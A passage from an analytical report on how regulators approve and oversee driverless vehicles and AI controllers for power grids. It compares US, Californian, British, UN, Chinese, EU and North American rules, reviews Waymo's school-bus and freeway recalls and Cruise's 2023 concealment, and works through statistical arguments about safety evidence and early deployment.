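The same applies to a bill from Representative Kevin Mullin on access for emergency crews. It would require companies to staff an emergency hotline around the clock and answer calls within 30 seconds. Their vehicles would have two minutes to comply with an order to avoid an area, and the order could last up to 72 hours, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

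### California's rules of April 2026

States control much of what happens after federal certification. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deployment, and the state's Public Utilities Commission issues those for passenger services. A company normally tests with a safety driver, then without one, before it can deploy.

The DMV's proposal for its new rules required 50,000 test miles in a light vehicle at each stage. By the zero-event bound, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the rate is below

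3 ÷ 50,000 = 60 per million miles,

or about 16 times Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77. The mileage can reveal common faults, but the permit has to rest on other evidence too.

The rules adopted on 28 April 2026 set training and qualification requirements for remote staff. They also require companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and keep their vehicles out of emergency areas when officials order it. During the San Francisco blackout, a city employee had waited 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline. Regulators can easily check how quickly a company answers, but a quick answer helps clear the street only if the person who answers can get the car moved.

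California's DMV can now restrict where, when or how a fleet operates instead of suspending its whole permit. It used this power in November to take Waymo's driverless cars off freeways (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). A regulator that can only suspend a whole service may hesitate to act on a fault that affects a small part of it.

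### Approval in Britain, the UN system and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to get government authorisation before it can legally treat a vehicle as self-driving. A named company must answer for how the vehicle drives, and a service with nobody in charge on board needs a licensed operator. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

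Under the Act, the government must write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than beating the average. Suppose drunk, tired and distracted drivers account for 10% of miles but 40% of injury crashes. The other drivers' crash rate is then

0.6 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 67%

of the average, so a vehicle with 20% fewer crashes than average would still fall short. As with any benchmark of attentive drivers, the mileage data to test this are missing. The government planned to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027, with a separate permit scheme for earlier taxi and bus pilots.

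The UN's new regulation on automated driving systems would cover far more than the motorway systems in Regulation 157. A national authority would audit the manufacturer's safety management, assess its safety case and test the vehicle. The manufacturer would then have to report on how the vehicle performs in service. Other countries that apply the regulation would accept the approval.

A UN working party endorsed the draft in January 2026 and submitted it for a vote in June. Regulations adopted at a June session normally take effect early the next year, so this one could not bind manufacturers before 2027. A parallel text contains similar technical requirements for countries that rely on self-certification, such as the United States.

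China has been preparing a mandatory national standard for automated driving. The version sent for approval, completed on 16 June 2026, had no legal force yet. It would require a car to choose a reasonable response with its own systems when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) links this requirement to the Wuhan stoppage and argues that Baidu will have to prove its cars can cope without a connection.

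Much depends on how testers interpret "reasonable", because even stopping in a traffic lane is a response by the car's own systems. A useful test would cut the car's connection on different roads and judge where it stops, including when many other cars lose their connections at the same time.

### The EU AI Act and critical infrastructure

The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk when they are used as safety components in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Mondaq (2026) advises power companies with European operations to check whether their systems are in this category.

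The Act does not always make clear which components are safety components. As adopted, it defines them as components that perform a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property, which could include a controller that sets the output of power stations. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as equipment that protects the infrastructure but is not needed to run it, such as water-pressure monitors. A utility could use this narrower description to argue that its dispatch controller is not a safety component.

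Article 14 requires designers to make human oversight of a high-risk system effective. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, avoid relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop it in a safe state. Companies that use the system must give these people training and authority.

This requirement covers most parts of human override but does not specify how quickly a person must be able to act. It also leaves engineers to work out what a safe state is for a grid. For the 200,000 home batteries in the earlier example, gradually reducing output could satisfy the requirement, but cutting them all off at once would not.

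For infrastructure, the system's provider carries out the assessment without an outside body. It has to manage risks, document the design, test accuracy and arrange for the system to keep logs. National authorities can demand corrections or remove a system from the market. If an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days of finding out.

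The EU has delayed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Under the Act's transition rules, most systems in service by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. A utility that installs an AI controller in 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14.

The Act's main high-risk duties do not apply directly to vehicles, because EU vehicle-approval law already covers them. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

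### Grid standards and state inquiries in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops mandatory reliability standards for North America's main power grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and enforces them in the United States. The standards apply to an AI controller mainly through the company that uses it, and neither body certifies the controller before it is switched on.

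Mondaq describes several ways these rules affect AI. Any system with access to important grid computers must meet requirements for access control and managing changes, which is difficult if engineers update the model often or the system works with little oversight. A company may face penalties if an AI decision causes a reliability violation, although lawyers are unsure whether regulators would treat that decision exactly like a human one. If several generators use similar AI models to bid in electricity markets, regulators could suspect collusion even if nobody intended it.

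The standards also require certified human operators in the control rooms that run the main grid. But certification does not test whether an operator can judge a particular AI system's decisions or take over after it fails, so a utility could meet this requirement and still have weak human override.

State utility commissions oversee local electricity companies. As of August 2026, none had issued rules on how utilities use AI in operations, according to Mondaq. Arizona's commission had opened the only formal inquiry. It asked electric, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, buying energy and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October.

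New York then went further on 17 September, when its commission gave utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for managing it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission plans to compare those policies with recognised governance frameworks. The inventory is close to the reporting duty RAND recommends.

### The rules compared

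| Rules and status | Who certifies | Evidence required | Human control required | Who can stop operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle standards, in force | Manufacturer | Compliance of equipment | Driver's controls, unless exempt | NHTSA, mainly through recalls |
| Zoox exemption, to July 2028 | NHTSA grants the exemption | Equal overall safety, then regular reports | Remote assistants always available | NHTSA, including an order to stop the whole fleet |
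| California rules, adopted April 2026 | State agencies issue permits | Staged testing and safety information | Trained remote staff and rapid contact for emergency crews | State agencies, for all or part of a service |
| UK Act, not yet fully in effect | Government | Safety judged against published principles | A responsible person on board or a licensed operator | Government |
| UN regulation, draft endorsed January 2026 | National approval authority | Audit, safety case, tests and service reports | Depends on the system's design | National authorities |
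| Chinese standard, draft of June 2026 | Government approval | Compliance with the standard | The car must cope if remote help fails | National and local authorities |
| EU AI Act for infrastructure, from December 2027 | Provider | Risk management, testing, documents and logs | Trained people able to override and stop the system | The user or national authorities |
| North American grid standards, in force | No separate certification of AI | Company's compliance with reliability and security rules | Certified control-room operators | Grid operators, or regulators through enforcement |

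Regulators require prior approval more often for cars than for infrastructure, even though a grid failure can affect millions of people. Grid regulators have traditionally judged whether a utility keeps the whole network reliable and let the utility choose its software. This approach works less well when nobody can explain how the software will respond to an unfamiliar event.

Aviation relies much more on approval in advance. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify an airliner's design before the plane carries passengers, but it lets qualified employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking. The agency certified the Boeing 737 MAX with MCAS on board and grounded it, for 20 months, only after two crashes. The rule for US nuclear plants is useful for handling changes after approval. Owners can make some changes without permission, but they need approval for any that would more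 than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident.

### Prior approval or self-certification with recalls

Self-certification lets the company that profits from a launch make the first decision about it. A recall can fix a fault only after somebody has found it, perhaps because it has hurt someone. If the company also keeps its reasons secret, as Tesla has, outsiders cannot find mistakes before the public is exposed to them.

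Approval has costs too. A regulator may lack the expertise to assess a learned system, or may enforce a rule written for a different kind of car. A long review also delays any safety benefit. Suppose a fleet would drive 4 million miles a week, where human drivers would have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. If the fleet prevents 95% of them, a 26-week review costs

4 × 0.21 × 0.95 × 26 ≈ 21 serious crashes.

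If the fleet instead crashes three times as often as human drivers, and regulators take ten weeks to notice and stop it, launching without a review adds

4 × 0.42 × 10 ≈ 17 serious crashes.

With these invented figures, even a review that caught every dangerous fleet would be worthwhile only if the chance that a fleet was dangerous were above about 55%.

But fleets rarely start at that size. If the company begins with 40,000 miles a week, it will drive about a million miles in six months. Over that distance, human drivers would have about four injury crashes and the dangerous fleet about 12. Regulators would have a good chance of noticing the difference, and the expected number of additional serious crashes would be less than 0.5. A small launch followed by expansion in stages, as the Zoox exemption allows, therefore seems better than either a long review of the full fleet or an unrestricted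 launch.

Software updates complicate approval because a fleet may receive several while regulators are still collecting evidence. Requiring approval for every update would delay urgent fixes. A rule like the one for nuclear plants could require prior approval only for updates that remove a safeguard or let vehicles drive on a new type of road, and have the company report smaller changes.

The case for requiring approval before operation is stronger for power grids than for vehicle fleets, because staged expansion reveals less about rare emergencies on a grid and a recall cannot undo a blackout. Before an AI system takes closed-loop control of equipment whose failure could spread, a regulator should at least require an independent review of the system's tests, its limits and a demonstrated return to conventional control.

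## Correcting faults and updating software in service

Tests, safety cases and regulators all miss some faults, so an operator has to find and correct them while the public is using the service. Waymo has had to do this for faults involving school buses and freeway road works, and federal filings record much of what the company did and when.

### The correction cycle

| Step | What the operator does | How it can fail |
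|---|---|---|
| Detect | Searches vehicle records and complaints for unwanted behaviour | The records show a dangerous action as normal driving |
| Report | Tells the regulator what happened | The report leaves out an important fact |
| Find the cause | Traces the behaviour to a component or a recent change | Several causes produce the same behaviour |
| Change the software | Corrects the cause | The fix covers only the cases engineers know about |
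| Test for new faults | Replays old situations as well as the one that went wrong | The fix changes behaviour in a situation nobody replays |
| Release in stages | Updates a few vehicles first | A rare fault appears only after every vehicle has the update |
| Check the remedy | Compares later events with the earlier rate | There are too few events to tell |

An operator can also restrict the service until a fix is ready. Waymo did this on 20 April 2026 after its cars had trouble with flooded roads, and NHTSA (2026) lists the restriction as an interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles. CBS News reported that Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Interim restrictions therefore need checking, as well as the final fix.

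### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street while children were getting off. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

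The Atlanta case prompted Austin's school district to review footage from its bus cameras. Its drivers had reported nothing, an assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The footage showed 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to the station's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

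Waymo's engineers had found one cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed the cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, so the car drove on. Avoiding obstruction and predicting traffic are both sensible functions, and each could have passed its own tests.

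A Waymo committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritised staying still for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. Testing such a change means checking both that cars wait for the bus and that they move off once it has gone.

Waymo wrote to the school district on 5 November that software updates were in place. By 20 November, the district had found five violations that happened after the letter, and it demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. (Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025)). All five happened by 14 November, when some cars may not yet have had the fix, so they show that Waymo's assurance was premature but not that the fix failed.

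Waymo refused to stop operating during those hours. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether Waymo had fixed the software and would file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to file one. All 3,067 affected vehicles already had the new software by then, so the recall put the fault on the public record without changing the cars.

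In early December, the district lent Waymo seven school buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. The district's transport director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that two or three more violations followed. The total number of violations reached 24 by mid-January.

One likely reason is that the violations had several causes. Waymo's filing links only 12 citations to the fault the company corrected, so at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations probably had other causes. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's count goes back to May 2025, before the August release. The violation on 12 January followed a remote agent's wrong answer, which an update to the car's priorities could not have prevented.

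In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### Testing whether the remedy worked

Waymo had received 20 citations in Austin by 1 December 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). That was about 15 weeks into the school year, so the rate was

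20 ÷ 15 ≈ 1.3 a week.

A 90% cut would reduce this to about 0.13 a week. By the zero-event bound, showing such a cut with 95% confidence takes

3 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 23 school weeks

without a citation, if the cars meet school buses as often as before.

There was little sign of a cut that large in the first weeks after the update. Austin recorded up to five violations between 17 November and mid-January, a period of about five and a half school weeks, excluding holidays. At the autumn rate of 1.5 a week, there would have been about eight. If the update had no effect, there would still be about a one in six chance of seeing five or fewer.

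The later record is much better. The last reported violation in Austin was on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). If the school calendar resembled the previous year's, about 21 school weeks passed between then and 9 November. With no citations in that time, the rate is below

3 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.14 a week,

so the cut is at least 89%. That is good evidence that Waymo's cars improved. It is weak evidence for the November 2025 update, because violations continued for four months after it. Later changes may have done most of the work.

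The calculation also depends on how often the cars encounter stopped school buses. If Waymo's fleet in Austin doubled, 21 weeks without a citation would be equivalent to 42 weeks at the old size. If the cars began to avoid streets with school buses, a period without citations would reveal little about how they behave near a bus. Waymo could resolve this uncertainty by publishing the weekly number of these encounters.

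Citations may also miss some violations. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it was reviewing happened after the remedy, but the published counts for Austin and Atlanta show more before the remedy than after. The agency must therefore know of other incidents or be counting them differently.

### Road works on freeways

Waymo opened its freeway service to passengers in November 2025. At the launch, one of its engineering directors said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). The company therefore knew about the hazard before its cars began entering road works. The table is based on NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) up to June, and on Kelety for November.

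| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymos in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into planned road works six times |
| From 20 April | Waymo's safety committee meets and restricts freeway driving until the company has improved how it handles closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
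| 8 June | The Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | Waymo starts to install new software |
| 25 June | It starts to return cars to freeways |
| 29 June | The last driverless cars receive the update |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
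| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars returned to freeways in July. Waymo's filing shows that the return began in late June, four days before the last cars had the new software, but does not specify whether only updated cars returned.

The first correction improved how Waymo identified and responded to planned closures. It did not prevent the May incursions, in which the software failed to recognise the road works, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. In the school-bus fault, the software also gave too much weight to a reasonable aim.

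The June update was broader. It improved recognition of road works, gave them higher priority and slowed cars that might be in them. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. The update improved the response to emergency vehicles as well, but only when a car detected that it might be in road works, so it may have made no difference on Interstate 280, where the patrol cars were slowing ordinary traffic.

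The 19 weeks between the return and the next reported incursion could easily have been mistaken for success. When several cars meet the same badly marked closure, they tend to make the same mistake, so seven incursions in one day are closer to one event than to seven. Waymo's filing lists incursions on three dates in roughly the first 27 weeks of the freeway service. At that rate, 19 weeks would contain

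19 × 3 ÷ 27 ≈ 2.1

such dates on average, and the chance of having none would be e^(−2.1), or about 12%, even if the update had achieved nothing. Showing a 90% cut in this way would take 270 weeks, or more than five years.

Counting the closures that cars pass correctly would be much faster. If they passed 3,000 varied closures without an error, the failure rate would be below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, so it could collect this evidence without relying on the software alone. It would have to treat each specialist takeover near road works as a possible failure.

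California's DMV will lift its ban only if there is evidence that the cars can detect and respond to road works and emergency vehicles. This is a better condition than a fixed number of weeks without incidents, provided the tests include closures that Waymo did not know about in advance.

### Releasing an update in stages

A fleet of self-driving cars repeats a mistake until engineers change its software. Every car can then improve within days, but a bad update spreads just as fast. Fines correct human drivers one at a time. About 98% of the people who received a school-bus citation in Austin in the autumn of 2025 did not get a second, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Comparing Waymo's whole fleet with one of those drivers is unfair, because the fleet drives far more.

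Staged release, in which an update goes to a small share of vehicles first, limits the damage a faulty update can do. Suppose an update causes a dangerous manoeuvre once in 100,000 miles, and engineers need a week to notice and withdraw it. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would make 20 such manoeuvres. If only 5% of the cars had the update, there would be one.

The small release has to last long enough to reveal the fault. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the updated cars have to drive

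3 × 100,000 = 300,000 miles,

which takes three weeks. A fault that appears once in 10 million miles would need 30 million miles, or 15 weeks with the whole fleet. By then the company would probably have released something newer, so staged release mainly catches common faults.

Miles driven are a poor measure of how well an update has been tested when a fault appears only in a particular situation. Waymo's August 2025 software reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first event that the company later traced to it happened on 22 September. The earlier stages of the rollout may have included too few encounters with school buses to reveal the fault. A company could require a minimum number of encounters with buses, road works and emergency vehicles before it moves an update to the next stage.

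Delaying an urgent fix out of caution keeps vehicles with the fault on the road. Returning to the previous software can be quicker, but it removes whatever the newer version improved. A temporary limit on the service gives engineers time to release a fix carefully. The limit that Austin's school district asked for would have covered just over eight hours a day, in one city and only on school days. Accepting it for a few weeks would have been reasonable once Waymo knew the cause and was preparing a fix.

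### Cruise and the cost of withholding information

Austin's school district had its own cameras, but regulators usually depend on the operator to tell them what a car did. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, failed to do this after its car dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023.

Cruise staff met state and federal officials the next day. Some of the staff knew that the car had dragged the woman about 20 feet but did not mention it. A review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, found that they had meant to let a video show what happened and that a poor internet connection may have prevented officials from seeing all of it.

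California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October after finding that the cars were unsafe without a driver and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. In November, it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

The software fix took about five weeks, but the consequences of the concealment lasted much longer. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. It also admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, though it cited cost and competition.

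A regulator that trusts an operator's reports can restrict vehicles on one type of road or in one situation while engineers fix a fault. If the reports may be false, the regulator cannot tell how far the fault extends, and stopping the whole fleet becomes the safer choice.

### Model drift in grids and plants

An infrastructure model can become less accurate even if nobody updates it, because conditions change after training. This is called model drift. Suppose engineers trained a model to forecast electricity demand when a region had 500 megawatts of rooftop solar panels, and the region now has 800. At noon on a sunny day, the forecast could be as much as 300 megawatts too high, because customers draw less from the grid than they did on similar days in the training data.

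Drift usually starts small, which makes it hard to separate from ordinary error. If the forecast's daily errors typically vary by 100 megawatts, the average error over *n* days varies by 100 ÷ √*n*. For a steady error of 30 megawatts to be twice as large as that variation, engineers need

(2 × 100 ÷ 30)² ≈ 44 days

of records. They can at least compare each forecast with what customers actually used. Drift in a controller is harder to detect, because nobody sees what would have happened with different settings.

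The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, but the model may have influenced those data. Suppose a model flags transformers that run hot, and crews repair each one before it fails. The new records will contain many hot transformers that did not fail. A model retrained on them could learn that heat is harmless and stop flagging it. The utility can avoid this by recording every repair and what the crew found inside.

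### Change control for models that keep changing

Safety rules for plants and grids are mostly written for systems that engineers approve and then rarely change. IEC 61508, for example, requires engineers to analyse the effects of a change to safety software and repeat the tests it affects. If a utility retrains a controller every week but needs four weeks to trial each version alongside operators, no version finishes its trial before the next one arrives. The utility would do better to retrain when monitoring shows drift, and to keep the approved version until its replacement has passed its trial.

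Rules on software changes can also fail to cover retraining. NERC's CIP-010 standard requires utilities to record the software installed on important grid computers and authorise changes to it. The standard is for security, so it does not require them to test whether a model makes good decisions. Retraining may replace only a file of learned numbers, so a utility could argue that the installed software has not changed.

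An accident in July 2024 shows the danger of treating settings files as harmless data. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file of detection settings that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at airlines and hospitals. The company released new versions of its program in stages, but not files of this kind. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

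Medical regulation offers a way to approve changes without a full review each time. US Food and Drug Administration guidance from December 2024 describes how a manufacturer can submit a plan specifying which parts of an AI device may change and how the manufacturer will test the changes. The EU AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider defined in its original assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment.

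A plan for a grid controller might allow retraining on new demand data if the new version passes every earlier test, including simulated emergencies, and stays inside the same safety envelope. New sensors or new kinds of action would need fresh approval. The plan should compare each version with the one that the regulator originally approved as well as with the last one. If every monthly update may raise the loading on a line by 2%, twelve permitted updates would raise it by

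1.02¹² − 1 ≈ 27%.

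## Weighing efficiency against safety and human control

A controller that loads a power line 2% more each month delivers more electricity through it, so the utility has a reason to allow every increase. To judge whether the increases justify the loss of safety and human control, the utility needs to know how large the gains are. Many published figures for such gains come from models rather than working systems.

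### Gains from driverless vehicles

The best-measured gain is in safety. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes comes from real driving, though nobody has yet shown a reduction in deaths.

Mobility matters most to people who cannot drive because of age or disability. Counting rides overstates the gain in mobility, since many passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi or a bus. Counting trips that people could not have made before would be a better measure. Former drivers also gain time. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that such benefits might outweigh some extra crashes at first, because people already accept the danger of driving to get somewhere.

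The 68% increase in lane capacity in the earlier following-distance example is only a calculation. Labour savings are more certain, but the company still has to pay remote staff and the workers who recover stranded cars.

### Gains on grids

RAND modelled three uses of AI in Europe during one very cold week, when heating homes strained the grid. The most useful one, which adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings, more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. A system that moved electricity use to cheaper hours, for example by delaying a washing machine until the evening, increased reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand but barely changed prices. Automatic control of wind-farm turbines saved almost nothing.

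The yearly saving is probably well below 10%, because reducing demand is most valuable in a cold week. Suppose a year has four such weeks, each costing three times as much as an ordinary week, and the AI saves nothing in the other 48. The saving over the year is then

(4 × 3 × 0.10) ÷ (4 × 3 + 48) = 2%.

van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024), in *The use of AI for improving energy security*, found that AI helped on customers' premises but found no evidence that it helped on the grid's side of the meter. They caution that their method may explain this. They also found that combining several AI applications would not necessarily improve energy security across the board, so a utility cannot simply add up the gains.

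The largest modelled gain therefore doesn't require AI to control the grid itself. If the software fails in one building, its manager can go back to an ordinary thermostat. The risk grows when one company's software controls thousands of buildings. RAND warns that an AI system might divert energy from older, less efficient homes if doing so improved the grid's overall performance.

AI could free transmission capacity by responding quickly to faults. For example, two parallel lines might each be able to carry 1,000 megawatts continuously, or 1,200 for 15 minutes before overheating. Without a quick response, the operator has to limit the total to 1,000 megawatts, because either line might have to carry everything if the other fails. If an AI system can reduce the flow within 15 minutes of a fault, the limit rises 20%, to 1,200 megawatts, but the grid then depends on that response. If the AI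 fails and operators need 20 minutes to do the same job, the second line overheats and the grid loses all 1,200 megawatts.

Extra capacity could also carry renewable energy that grids now waste. Operators curtail, or hold back, generation that the grid cannot use or carry. Scotland curtailed more than 10 terawatt-hours of wind power in 2025, 22% more than the year before, according to EM-Power Europe's *Optimizing Grid Operation* (2026). An extra 200 megawatts of capacity could deliver at most 1.75 terawatt-hours a year, so better control might recover part of this energy but could not replace new lines.

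Some of AI's benefits have been measured. Balkan Green Energy News reports that an AI tool cuts the error in Elia's forecasts of system imbalance by 41%. Elia is Belgium's transmission operator. In a 2025 field trial in Phoenix, Emerald AI's software cut a computing cluster's power use by 25% for three hours at peak demand. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* cites a review that found dozens of documented improvements in energy systems, though researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures.

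| Gain | Size | Type of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes | 82% | Measured | One company, on city streets |
| More cars per lane | 68% | Calculated | Depends on the assumed braking |
| Less energy for cooling | 9–21% | Measured at a few sites | Too short to reveal rare failures |
| Smaller errors in imbalance forecasts | 41% | Measured | Saves money only if operators act on it |
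| Lower electricity costs | About 10% | Modelled | Covers one cold week |

### Kalra and Groves's case for early deployment

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, makes the best-known argument for accepting a modest safety gain early. It compares allowing consumers to use automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

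Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe how they calculated the difference. A user of the model chooses how fast travel grows, how safe ordinary cars become, how soon people adopt automated cars and how much those cars change the demand for travel. The user also sets how safe automated cars are at first, how quickly they improve and whether older ones can be upgraded. The model calculates yearly deaths with and without automated cars, but does not predict any of these inputs.

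The researchers ran 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two.

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Cars are nearly perfect (about 90% safer) by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars account for 80% of US miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
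| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. The cars are equally safe from 2040 in both futures, so the difference comes from launching 20 years earlier. An early launch saved more lives in the near term in most of the 500 futures, and in the long term in all of them.

Such consistency is limited evidence because it depends on which futures the researchers considered. Waiting does little harm if cars can improve quickly before many people use them. Kalra and Groves thought this implausible, since learned software improves with experience on the road. Yet Waymo reached its 82% reduction with about 4,000 cars and 271 million driverless miles, less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. This weakens the case for mass sales of cars that are only 10% safer, because experience with a small fleet might soon lead to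 much safer ones. However, delay does more harm once a fleet is as safe as Waymo's.

Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, when RAND published the study. RAND disclosed this, said it had not influenced the work, and had the report peer reviewed.

### Trust, risk transfer and whether improvement follows

Kalra herself warned that a backlash against a single crash could halt the industry, and she thought the right threshold probably lay between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Suppose a region has 1,000 road deaths a year and a tenth of its driving moves to automated cars. Cars that are 20% safer than human drivers save

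1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 20 lives a year,

and cars that are 80% safer save 80. Launching the first kind three years before the second is ready saves 60 lives. If a notorious crash then led to a ban that kept out the better cars for five years, it would cost 400. The early launch is worthwhile only if the chance of such a ban is below 60 ÷ 400, or 15%.

Nobody can estimate that chance well. California suspended Cruise in 2023 but let Waymo continue, whereas China stopped issuing new licences to the whole industry after Baidu's cars stalled in Wuhan. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites research suggesting that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. Waymo's injury record is between five and six times as good as the human benchmark,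 which passes the lower threshold but falls far short of the higher one.

Better statistics may not close that gap, partly because averages can't show whether a human would have done better in a particular crash. Koopman argues in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* that people will ask this after a dramatic crash. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* attributes part of the gap to drivers who compare the technology with an idealised version of themselves.

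The people who bear the risk may also differ from those who benefit. Unlike robotaxi passengers, pedestrians do not choose to be exposed to the cars. Koopman and Widen add that an early launch can expose today's road users to extra danger for the benefit of future ones. This objection is strongest against RAND's 2016 suggestion of allowing cars that are not yet as safe as human drivers. It is weaker against cars that are 10% safer on average, unless the risk to some group has risen.

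Even a real 10% improvement may owe nothing to the automated driver. Suppose automatic emergency braking makes a new car 20% safer than the average car, and switching on the automation then raises its crash rate by 12.5%. The result is

0.80 × 1.125 = 0.90,

or 10% safer than average, but worse than the same car with a human driver. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis of one automation feature that needed a supervising driver, in which early adopters had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than off. A fair test would therefore compare automated cars with equally well-equipped human-driven ones. When insurers' data allowed roughly this comparison for Waymo, most of its advantage remained.

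Safety may also stop improving. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. Such cars would be more dangerous than today's traffic, but a regulator looking for specific defects might find nothing to recall, and the company would have little reason to improve them.

Cheaper travel could also cancel a small safety gain. If cars are 10% safer per mile but people travel 12% more, deaths rise slightly, because 0.90 × 1.12 ≈ 1.01. If cars are 80% safer, travel would have to grow to five times its current level to cancel the gain. Kalra and Groves's model lets users vary the demand for travel, so it can account for this effect, and the dispute is over which values to use.

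In *Selling AI*, Bailey and Erickson (2019) object that promoters present driverless cars as the only solution to road deaths, which draws attention away from other measures. In the example region, better crossings and lower speed limits that cut deaths by 2% would also save 20 lives a year. A government can do both, but it should compare the money and time each requires.

### A rare failure that cancels the gain

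The 20 lives saved in the example assume that cars crash independently. Now suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of a common-cause failure, such as a faulty update, that kills 200 people before the company can stop the fleet. The expected loss is

0.10 × 200 = 20 lives a year,

which cancels the whole gain.

The fleet would probably look successful for years. Its chance of going five years without the failure is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If it did, the company could truthfully report that the fleet had saved 100 lives. By the zero-event bound, the company would need about 30 years without the failure to show that its yearly chance was below 10%.

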